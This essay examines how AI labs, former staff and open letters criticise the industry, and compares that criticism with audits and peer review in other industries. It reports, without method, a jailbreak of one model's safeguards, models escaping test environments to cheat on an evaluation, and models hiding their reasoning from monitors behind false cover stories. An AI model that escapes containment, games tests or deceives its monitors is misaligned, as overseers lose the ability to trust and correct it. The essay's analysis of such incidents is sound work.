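A one-sided test of the same model had far larger consequences. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too good at hacking for general release, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found a way round some of these safeguards within days of Fable 5's launch on 9 June.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gave the fullest account of what followed, mostly from unnamed sources. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the problem. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality,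 so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirmed the next day that Fable 5 had returned.

Amazon's motives are unclear. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which makes a simple attack on a competitor less plausible, but it also develops its own models and has invested in OpenAI. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) could not establish whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. An unnamed source told Politico that officials had asked for feedback. Amazon said only that governments often consult it about security risks and that it does not share the details.

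At least five companies besides Amazon also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before the launch. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models.

The dispute was mainly about what Amazon's finding meant. Anthropic accepted that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard, but said on the day of the order that the weaknesses they had found were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported tests to support this, in which Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how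 to exploit one flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic tested on this task could do the same.

These tests were also one-sided, because Anthropic ran them and badly wanted its product back. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, gave the company some outside support. After reading Amazon's report, she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, and that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. But Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, and administration officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities.

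Both companies could have been right, because a safeguard may fail to block something it should block and the failure may still give an attacker nothing new. To tell whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous, officials needed someone with no stake in the answer to run the same test on other models. The published accounts mention no such comparison before the order.

Amazon's finding led Anthropic to train a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more harmless programming work. It is less clear whether a private warning would have been enough. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem instead of dismissing it. Anthropic's side said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the models and no details of the threat.

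After the controls ended, Anthropic said it was drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools allow
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. If labs agree on such a scale before they know whose model will fail next, it will be harder for testers to exaggerate a rival's weakness or for developers to play down their own. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all invested in Anthropic, so someone else needs to apply any scale they draft together.

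## What researchers say after leaving, and what they sign together

The companies that test one another's models also compete, invest in one another and share many of the same faults. People who have left a lab have fewer of these ties and no longer need a manager's approval to speak. Those who have worked at two labs can criticise both for a fault they share. Employees of several companies can also criticise shared faults by signing a letter together.

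### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026), he said both companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety.

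*The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reported that Coxon's announcement drew 159 million views. Newton, a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, had just argued that AI companies' own interests make them flawed messengers about the dangers of AI. That objection applies less to Coxon, because he had given up his job and his post gave customers no reason to leave one of his former employers for the other.

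Coxon's main charge was a judgement about the companies' priorities, so outsiders could not look it up the way they could check whether xAI had published a system card. He also claimed that some people working on AI think it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. That was easier to check, because those people could confirm it themselves. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with his post. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that month that there was a nonzero chance of AI destroying humanity within the next decade, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). Hubinger's statement is much weaker than Coxon's accusation, since someone could agree with Hubinger and still think Anthropic was behaving responsibly.

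### Whether Coxon moved Amodei

Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published his first essay calling for slower AI progress. Much had already happened by then, so the resignation did not necessarily force him to act.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose, about a week apart, that their models broke out of tests and into real computer systems |
| 5–6 September | OpenAI publishes several warnings about the risks of AI |
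| 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation |
| The same week | Altman tells his staff that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other labs |
| 10 September | Two more researchers, who recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publicise their concerns |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |

The summer's security incidents had already changed what both companies did. In OpenAI's case, models escaped from a test environment through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to cheat on a test of hacking skill. Both companies then paused some evaluations. Mint reported that OpenAI also slowed parts of its model development and paused some training. Before Coxon left, Anthropic had said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

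OpenAI's warnings also preceded Coxon's post. By 9 September, Fortune had reported that Pachocki favoured voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. OpenAI's leaders were therefore already moving towards the position that Amodei took on 12 September. The incidents could explain why Coxon, Pachocki and Amodei all spoke within about a week.

Coxon's resignation is more likely to have affected when Amodei published his essay than what he proposed in it. Amodei can write quickly, as the Pentagon memo showed, so four days would have been long enough to write the essay. But the essay also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and a company would probably need longer than four days to agree to that. There is little direct evidence, because Anthropic never responded directly to Coxon. Dated drafts of the essay or early correspondence with the evaluators could show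 whether the proposals came before the resignation.

The essay also addressed only part of Coxon's complaint. Amodei wrote that companies must slow the improvement of AI, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous*, 2026). The day after Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders went further than Amodei. He agreed with Coxon and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders had called for AI safeguards before, but he was clearly responding to Coxon.

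### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train models to use computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. About three months after leaving, he published a long criticism of the company, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). He dated it 26 November and updated it on 1 December, the day after Amodei's second essay. He argues that Anthropic's good intentions give its staff a reason to think badly of other labs.

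Employees who believe their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Giving up part of the lead for safety then looks like a moral loss as well as a commercial one. Zarkesh says he gradually became disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

Anthropic justifies advancing the frontier largely on the grounds that it does not trust other labs to lead. If its staff came to trust OpenAI, Zarkesh writes, they would find it harder "to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds". He thinks this gives the company an incentive to stay pessimistic about its competitors' intentions, especially Altman's. Staff also have a personal incentive, because people who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work may do harm.

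On this theory, Anthropic's staff will tend to see a rival's safety measure as a competitive move. *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the letter, applies the theory to OpenAI's publication of its pretraining losses in November. Zarkesh called that disclosure "a true olive branch", because labs guard such figures closely and OpenAI could not be sure anyone would reciprocate. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, he objected that Amodei's essay dismissed it in one sentence.

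He gives three examples of how competition changed Anthropic:

- The company was at first unsure whether to do research on capabilities at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.
- In February 2026 it removed its commitment to pause alone under certain conditions.
- It decided to drop zero data retention, an arrangement under which it keeps no record of what a customer's users ask or what Claude answers, and then reversed that decision. Without such records, a company has more difficulty investigating misuse.

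Zarkesh also blames Anthropic for speeding up Chinese developers through distillation (training one model on another's answers) and for pressing OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI. He thinks the company's hostility towards competitors and China has hampered cooperation.

He also believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. He praises the company's alignment research, its work on regulation and the precedents it set for transparency. He thinks it made real sacrifices when it admitted outside evaluators, delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work.

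### How far to believe Zarkesh

The letter is most valuable as testimony about how Zarkesh and his colleagues thought, which an outsider could not have given. His account does not flatter him. He says he saw the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after he left, and that he now considers his former attitude to Altman "far too cynical", as EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reported.

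He is less authoritative on whether Anthropic has made the world worse. That depends on how fast OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs would have moved without Anthropic, and running an infrastructure team gave him no special insight into that.

Distrust of OpenAI may also be justified even when people have a motive for it. Zarkesh accepts that it has historical causes, and says he was once frightened by how lightly OpenAI seemed to take some risks. His theory of bias fits Amodei's Pentagon memo well, since Amodei attributed OpenAI's safeguards mainly to a wish to placate employees, but it fits the 2025 joint tests poorly, because Anthropic's researchers rated OpenAI's o3 highly. The bias may affect how Anthropic's staff judge OpenAI's motives more than how they score its models.

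OpenAI's disclosure could also be strategic and helpful at once. Zarkesh concedes that OpenAI may expect to gain a competitive advantage from a limit based on pretraining loss. Anthropic's staff could still find the figures useful without trusting Altman.

*Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing Business Insider, that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter. Amodei's second essay was not a reply, but in it he defended the company's record, writing that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead to serve its mission. Zvi replied that Anthropic only sometimes makes such sacrifices. He also pointed out that Amodei himself had admitted a company can lead a race to the top from second place. If so, Anthropic doesn't need the most capable model to set an example, although other labs might ignore a company that had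 fallen far behind.

Zarkesh's practical objection to the race to the top is that people who feel insulted are unlikely to copy the person who insulted them. He wants Amodei and Altman to talk to each other directly, and he urges his former colleagues to meet more people outside the company. Both suggestions would take little effort, but each leader would need some way to check what the other told him, and they would have to avoid any agreement that competition law forbids.

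### What people who leave may gain

Former employees can still have a financial interest in the lab they left. Zarkesh worked at Anthropic for about 22 months. On a four-year vesting schedule, which is common in the industry, he would have earned a little under half of his first grant of shares. If he still holds them, he criticised Anthropic against his own financial interest.

A new job can have the opposite effect. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, left in May 2024 and accused the company of putting "shiny products" before safety. He joined Anthropic within weeks. He knew OpenAI first-hand, but his new employer benefited from his criticism. A researcher who hopes to work at OpenAI also has a reason to praise it, so former employees should disclose their future employers as well as their past ones.

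Leaving with a warning can also make researchers famous, whether or not they want it. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying "the world is in peril". He later wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had not expected the letter to spread so widely or to bring invitations from podcasts and news programmes. Researchers who resign after him will know that such attention is possible.

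Sharma wrote that he and his colleagues "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*). He gave no specific reason for leaving, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted, so Anthropic had no particular decision to defend or reverse. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising strategy and ChatGPT's potential for manipulating users, as she explained in the New York Times. OpenAI could respond by changing its advertising plans, and readers could later see whether it had.

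Zarkesh's theory of motivated reasoning also applies to researchers who leave. Someone who gave up a well-paid job for moral reasons will find it more comfortable to believe the company does harm, just as those who stay will find it more comfortable to believe it does good.

People who leave a lab are not a fair sample of its employees' opinions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a lab's 1,000 employees think it is reckless. If 20% of those critics leave and 2% of everyone else does, 20 critics and 18 others will leave. More than half of the leavers would consider the lab reckless, compared with 10% of the original staff. Critics who leave are also more likely than other leavers to publish their reasons. A resignation letter can reveal something outsiders didn't know, but many such letters are poor evidence of what most employees believe.

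### Criticism from people who still work there

Current employees risk more than former ones because they still depend on the company for pay and unvested shares, so much of what they say publicly is cautious. In September Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned that models are increasingly able to tell when people are watching them, which makes their real behaviour harder to test. His warning was about the technology and applied to every leading lab. When Hubinger wrote on 12 September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", he was agreeing with his own chief executive.

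The two Anthropic employees who backed Coxon took a greater risk, because he had just called their employer irresponsible. They agreed with him under their own names, so readers could take their jobs into account. Their posts suggest that Anthropic tolerates some public dissent, at least when it comes from well-known researchers and concerns a danger that its leaders already acknowledge.

Anonymous sources went further in November. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The article cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some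 insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several called their leaders out of touch with the risks.

Parts of this account have independent support. Both companies had admitted that their models escaped from tests, which makes it more believable that newer ones are hard to contain. But the charge against the executives rests on the sources' word. Even if all two dozen sources worked at Anthropic, they would be only about half of one per cent of its 5,300 employees, and some were outside the companies. The report is good evidence that serious disagreement exists, but it cannot show how common each view is or which company has the bigger problem.

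Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and pointed to the delay in its training. OpenAI mentioned new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's point is a fair objection to insiders who want to reserve the best models for internal use, since a model can escape from a company that never sells it. But neither company addressed the fear that executives would put profits first, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the Axios report included no executive's answer to it.

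Anonymity protected the sources' jobs, but it also limited what anyone could do with their claims. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees", which would require them to give up that protection. Outside evaluators could test the most important technical claim without exposing anyone, by comparing the internal models' behaviour with their written reasoning.

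### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former workers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reported their argument that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account while governments did not, and that confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so. Daniel Kokotajlo was among those who signed the letter, and the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

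The signatories asked every AI company for the same four things. Some of these now exist in part.

| Demand in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| No retaliation against staff who voice safety concerns | SB 53 protects some staff who report catastrophic dangers to officials or superiors, but not those who post publicly |
| An anonymous way to alert the public and regulators | SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous channel, but only an internal one |
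| A culture of open criticism | Some staff criticise their employers by name, while others speak only anonymously |
| No agreements that stop staff speaking out | OpenAI has dropped its standard non-disparagement clause, and Anthropic has limited its use of such clauses |

The letter does not account for all of this. OpenAI had begun withdrawing its clause a couple of weeks before the letter appeared, after Vox exposed it. Anthropic made its promise four months after the letter, but it was also facing complaints about its own severance agreements. In its response to the letter, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", but did not commit to any of the four demands.

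### Support for Anthropic from its rivals' staff

Employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic, their competitor, during its dispute with the Pentagon. Reece (2026) quoted the letter on 27 February, the day the talks collapsed. The signatories accused the government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

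The OpenAI employees who signed the letter acted against their company's commercial interest, since OpenAI stood to gain government business if Anthropic lost it. Google's position was more complicated because it owned part of Anthropic. The letter is therefore better evidence of sincere concern than a complaint about a competitor would be, especially for the OpenAI signatories.

A public list of names also makes it easier for others to join. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 employees would sign alone, 20 more would sign once they saw at least 10 names, and another 70 would sign once they saw at least 30. All 100 sign if everyone can see the list, but only 10 do if nobody can. If one of the first 10 decides not to sign, though, the next 20 see only nine names and don't sign either, so the letter ends up with nine signatures. Organisers can reduce this risk by promising not to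 publish any names until enough people have signed.

What the staff learned about one another did not bind their executives, and OpenAI announced its own deal the same day. The letter may have helped persuade OpenAI to strengthen the contract three days later, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the wider public anger.

### When a letter names no company

Neither letter singled out an AI company. This makes it easier to gather signatures from several labs, because nobody has to accuse their own employer or appear to be attacking a rival for gain. It also lets staff raise faults that all the labs share, which competitors tend to keep quiet about. Such a letter is less likely than an attack on one lab to start the spiral of distrust that Askell and colleagues describe. A letter asking every lab to slow down should also carry much less legal risk than a joint pause, because it involves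 employees petitioning their managers rather than companies agreeing to restrict output.

When a letter accuses the whole industry, no single company has to answer. The most careful lab gets no credit, and the least careful one can assume the letter is about another company. Readers also have little to check in such a general complaint. Coxon avoided part of this problem by naming two companies, but he said much the same about both, so his post did not help anyone tell which was safer.

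Signatories can keep most of the advantages of a general letter if they ask every company the same precise question and set a date for the answer. They could ask, for example, "Will you release all former employees from non-disparagement clauses?" A company has to answer yes or no, and if it doesn't reply, everyone can see that it hasn't said yes. Companies can agree to a vaguer request, such as one for a culture of open criticism, without changing anything.

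## Studies of whether public naming changes companies

A company can agree to a public demand without changing its conduct, so researchers testing whether criticism works have to measure conduct before and after the criticism, and ideally do the same for similar companies that were not criticised. Nobody seems to have done this for AI labs that criticise each other. The nearest evidence comes from facial analysis, computer security, chemicals and nuclear power.

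### Facial-analysis companies before and after an audit

In early 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of software that classifies faces in photographs as male or female. They ran products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, on portraits of members of African and European parliaments. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, adding products from Amazon and Kairos, and they reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The gap in the table is each product's error rate for the group it handled worst minus its error rate for the group it handled best.

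| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 8.7% | Unknown | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 6.6% | Unknown | 22.5 points |

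All three companies in the first audit improved, mostly on darker-skinned women, the group the audit had drawn attention to. That pattern is weaker evidence of the audit's influence than it looks, because the products already made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men and had little room to improve there. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, which is stronger evidence.

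The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is incomplete because nobody had tested their products in 2017. If Amazon's gap had been 49 points that year, Amazon would have narrowed it as much as IBM did without being publicly named. If the gap had been 31 points, Amazon would have made no progress. The 2018 figures are consistent with either possibility. The three audited companies improved, and the other two performed worse than those three in August 2018, but the figures can't establish how much the first three would have improved anyway.

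The two comparison companies were also unusual choices. Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because its founder had already responded publicly to *Gender Shades*. Kairos therefore had reason to act on the criticism, which would make the effect of naming look smaller than it was.

The effect of public naming is hard to separate from that of the private warning that came first. The researchers sent the three companies a version of the paper without company names on 19 December 2017, and the New York Times reported the results on 9 February 2018. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private warning, only two weeks after the newspaper story. It had probably started work before the results were public, though it also knew that publication was coming. Microsoft and Megvii took about 190 days to release theirs.

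The critics had some stake in the results. Buolamwini helped judge whether her own audit had worked. Gebru worked at Microsoft's research arm when *Gender Shades* appeared, and Microsoft's product had the lowest overall error rate of the three tested. But *Gender Shades* reported that Microsoft's product misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women, and anyone could buy access to all three products and test them.

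Success on this test did not mean the technology was fair. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial-recognition programs on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. IBM tried to fix its data by collecting photographs from Flickr, whose users had not agreed to appear in a facial-recognition dataset. It reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, but counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 16.97%.

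When the second audit named Amazon in January 2019, Amazon disputed its relevance, arguing that guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them. In June 2020 IBM left the facial-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to police until Congress regulated it. All three acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audits were at most one cause among several.

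### What 43 disputes about AI can show

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, cover many more disputes but in less depth. They searched earlier research, the news and a database of AI incidents, found 87 candidates and kept 43, each with identifiable people making a concrete demand of an identifiable company or public body. They excluded general online discussion. None of the 43 cases involves one AI lab criticising another.

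They sort outcomes into four levels. The counts below come from adding up the outcomes they list for each case, and one case can appear at more than one of the first three levels.

| Level | What changed | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Someone received compensation or a corrected decision | 7 |
| System | The organisation repaired or withdrew the AI system | 21 |
| Structural | A policy, law or wider practice changed | 15 |
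| Minimal or unresolved | Nothing of substance, or no result yet | 13 |

Thirty of the 43 disputes (70%) led to some change, but that share is a poor estimate of how often criticism works. Pi and colleagues looked for prominent, well-documented disputes and stopped adding cases once new ones revealed no new patterns. This is a sensible way to catalogue possible outcomes, but complaints that companies ignored rarely become prominent enough to be included.

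The catalogue of company responses is more useful. Pi and colleagues found six:

- denying responsibility, as when Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity
- denying or playing down the harm
- restricting who may complain, or where
- defending the system as better than the alternatives
- keeping information secret, for example as a trade secret
- making small concessions, or delaying

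A critic who counts a promise to change as a success will be wrong if the promise isn't kept. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace the formula it used to set disabled people's care budgets, but in March 2025 a court held the responsible department in contempt because it still had not finished doing so.

Disputes ended quickly when the harm was immediate, the responsible organisation was obvious and that organisation had an easy alternative. Four such disputes ended within the year they began. In one, the British government dropped an algorithm that had lowered school-leavers' exam grades and used their teachers' assessments instead. xAI's response to the Grok 4 complaints fits this pattern, since it published documents more readily than it strengthened safeguards.

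The cases about leading AI labs differ mainly in whether anyone could force the company to act. Authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books won a settlement of at least $1.5 billion, and the company had to destroy the files. Pi and colleagues could record no result from a hunger strike against Anthropic or from the 2023 open letter asking labs to pause the largest experiments. Both demanded that labs slow the development their business depends on, to prevent harm that had not yet happened. In 2018, Google's employees made the company give up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. They failed to stop Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government that barred Google from withdrawing its services.

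### Project Zero and its deadlines

Google's Project Zero is the closest long-running example of a company exposing its competitors' faults. Its staff look for security flaws in widely used software, including products from Apple, Microsoft and Samsung.

Google's Project Zero team follows a fixed timetable for disclosing software flaws (Google Project Zero, 2019). It reports a flaw privately to the company that makes the software, which then has 90 days to release a fix. If the company meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. If the company misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway, unless the company has committed to releasing a fix within 14 more days. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. If a company refuses to fix a flaw, the team publishes the flaw and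 its own assessment of the refusal.

Willis (2025) announced a trial of naming companies earlier. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now publishes the company's name, the product and the deadline, but does not describe the flaw. The trial was still running in November 2026.

Microsoft objected to the deadlines in January 2015, after Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's monthly update was due to fix it. Microsoft had asked Google to wait. Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, complained that the decision felt like a "gotcha" and that customers might suffer. The next month Project Zero introduced the 14-day extension. Its explanation mentions a company whose monthly update fell two days after a deadline, which matches Microsoft's complaint. This is one of the clearest examples of a company changing its conduct after a competitor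 criticised it publicly, although the company that changed was Google, which was publishing other companies' flaws.

Microsoft argued more broadly that the company making the software should decide when to disclose a flaw, because early publication helps attackers. Google's security researchers had left that decision to software companies for over a decade, and found that many fixes took more than six months and some companies never fixed the flaws. They also had growing evidence that attackers were finding many of the same flaws independently, so secrecy protected users less than it seemed to.

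By July 2025 Project Zero had 2,131 fixed or new reports under its 90-day deadline and had published 95 of the flaws without a fix. It describes the other 95.5% as fixed under deadline. Since it began offering a 14-day extension, companies have fixed about 85% of flaws within the original 90 days and another 12% during the extension. These high rates don't show what the deadline achieved, because there is no comparable figure for the years before it. Project Zero says that one company responded 40% faster over seven years and that another began issuing updates twice as often, but it names neither, so outsiders can't check these claims.

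Schoen (2022), a member of the team, published average repair times for three years. The overall average for 2021 comes from SecurityWeek.

| Company | Days in 2019 | Days in 2020 | Days in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 | 63 | 64 |
| Microsoft | 85 | 87 | 76 |
| Google | 49 | 22 | 53 |
| Linux | 32 | 22 | 15 |
| Others | 63 | 54 | 29 |
| All | 67 | 54 | 52 |

The overall fall is less impressive than it looks because about two-thirds of it comes from the row for others, which covers only 14 flaws in 2021 and may not contain the same companies each year. Apple improved by 7 days and Microsoft by 9, while Google got slightly slower. A change in which companies received the reports does not explain the fall, since weighting the 2021 times by each company's number of flaws in 2019 still gives an average of 53 days. The deadline had existed for years by 2019, so these figures cannot be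 used to measure the effect of introducing it.

Companies may also fix the flaws Project Zero reports faster by neglecting those reported by others. According to PortSwigger, Schoen warned that companies may act faster on his team's reports because they know the team will publish. Project Zero acknowledges that some companies have put its reports ahead of others that carry no deadline. If an engineer fixes a flaw reported by Project Zero 20 days sooner but delays fixing a more dangerous one by 20 days, the published figures improve even though users are worse off.

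Google Project Zero applies the same deadlines to Google's own products. *Reporting Transparency*, its public list of the flaws it has reported, showed six overdue on 3 November 2026. Five were in Google's Android software or its Pixel phones, and two of the Pixel flaws had been waiting 231 days for a fix. The sixth, in a Samsung product, was two days late. The list is evidence that the team isn't only trying to embarrass competitors. It also shows the limits of publicity, since a public deadline set by a team within Google did not get the company's phones fixed in time.

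Project Zero still chooses where to look. On the same day, 33 of the 44 reports within their deadline concerned Apple, Google's main rival in phone software. Apple's image-handling software may have many flaws, or the team may have been concentrating on it that autumn. Under the 2025 trial, Apple's name appears on the list either way. Google also decides which deadlines to extend. It had extended ten by July 2025, and at least five of those extensions involved flaws that also affected its own products, including four in Samsung modem chips used in some Pixel phones. There may have been good safety reasons for each extension, but a competitor without affected products might have decided differently.

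AI labs could copy the timetable for some faults, such as the weakness Amazon found in Fable 5's safeguards. But a jailbreak is often easier to reuse than a software flaw. Project Zero usually publishes one part of an attack, which a criminal would need skill and time to complete, whereas anyone can paste a working prompt into a chatbot. If a lab misses its deadline, it might therefore be fair to name the weakness and describe its severity without publishing the prompt. The timetable suits vaguer complaints, such as a poor safety culture, much less well, because nobody can tell on day 90 whether the company has fixed the problem.

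### Peer pressure in chemicals and nuclear power

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme relied on companies' disapproval of one another, without penalties. The American industry's trade association started it in 1989, five years after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution, plant safety and emergencies.

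*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical firms, using the toxic emissions data that American factories must report to the government. Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

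The association could in theory expel firms that ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the period King and Lenox studied. It also did not publish how well each firm complied, so customers and neighbours could not tell careful members from careless ones. A heavy polluter could gain respectability by joining and then do very little. The association later required members to get outside certification.

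King and Lenox measured both groups over several years, which Raji and Buolamwini did not. However, firms chose whether to join the programme. Heavy polluters may have joined because they were already in trouble, and might have improved even more slowly outside it. The study is good evidence that membership did not guarantee progress, but weaker evidence that membership slowed it.

American nuclear operators built a stricter system after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect and grade every plant. The teams include staff on loan from other operators. The institute keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the chief executives of all the operators at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to sit among peers who know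 its grade.

Besides embarrassing an executive, the institute could complain to the company's board. Its assessments also mattered to the industry's insurer, and a government regulator with the power to close plants backed it. In 1987 the regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. The institute then told the plant's owner that its management had failed, and the company's top executives soon left.

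Rees's account is a history based largely on interviews, and it can't isolate the effect of peer review. Every American nuclear operator belonged to the institute, so there was no comparison group, and the regulator was tightening its own rules at the same time. His explanation is still persuasive. Operators knew that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, so each had a strong interest in how the worst plant was run.

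AI labs are in a similar position to the extent that one lab's disaster would bring strict rules for everyone. But most American electricity companies of that period had regional monopolies, so unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, they could show each other their mistakes without losing customers. Confidential peer review of AI labs would also require the public to trust a group of companies that have already weakened their promises.

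### Grading AI labs

For the July 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute's staff gathered evidence on 33 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators and covered one more company.

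Between those two editions, OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C− to C. Anthropic stayed at C+, while Meta and xAI stayed at D. By July 2026, Meta had overtaken xAI, which received a failing grade.

xAI's record shows how poorly the grades track a response to criticism. Its grade was the same in December 2025 as in July, although it had published its first system card and a new safety framework in between. The graders may have thought the documents were bad, as AI Lab Watch did, or given more weight to other problems. Someone who looked only at the grades would conclude that nothing had happened.

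Averaging also hides changes that cancel out. Suppose a lab scores 2 out of 4 in all six areas. It then publishes far more about its tests, which raises its information sharing score to 4, but abandons a promise to pause, which lowers its safety frameworks score to 0. Its average is still 2, even though criticism could have caused the first change and competition the second.

Even without these problems, the index could not isolate the effect of criticism. Every large lab receives plenty of it from rivals, journalists, former staff and the index itself, so there is no lab that has escaped criticism to use for comparison. Between the editions, new laws also took effect in Europe and California, the indicators changed, and companies changed how much they chose to tell the institute.

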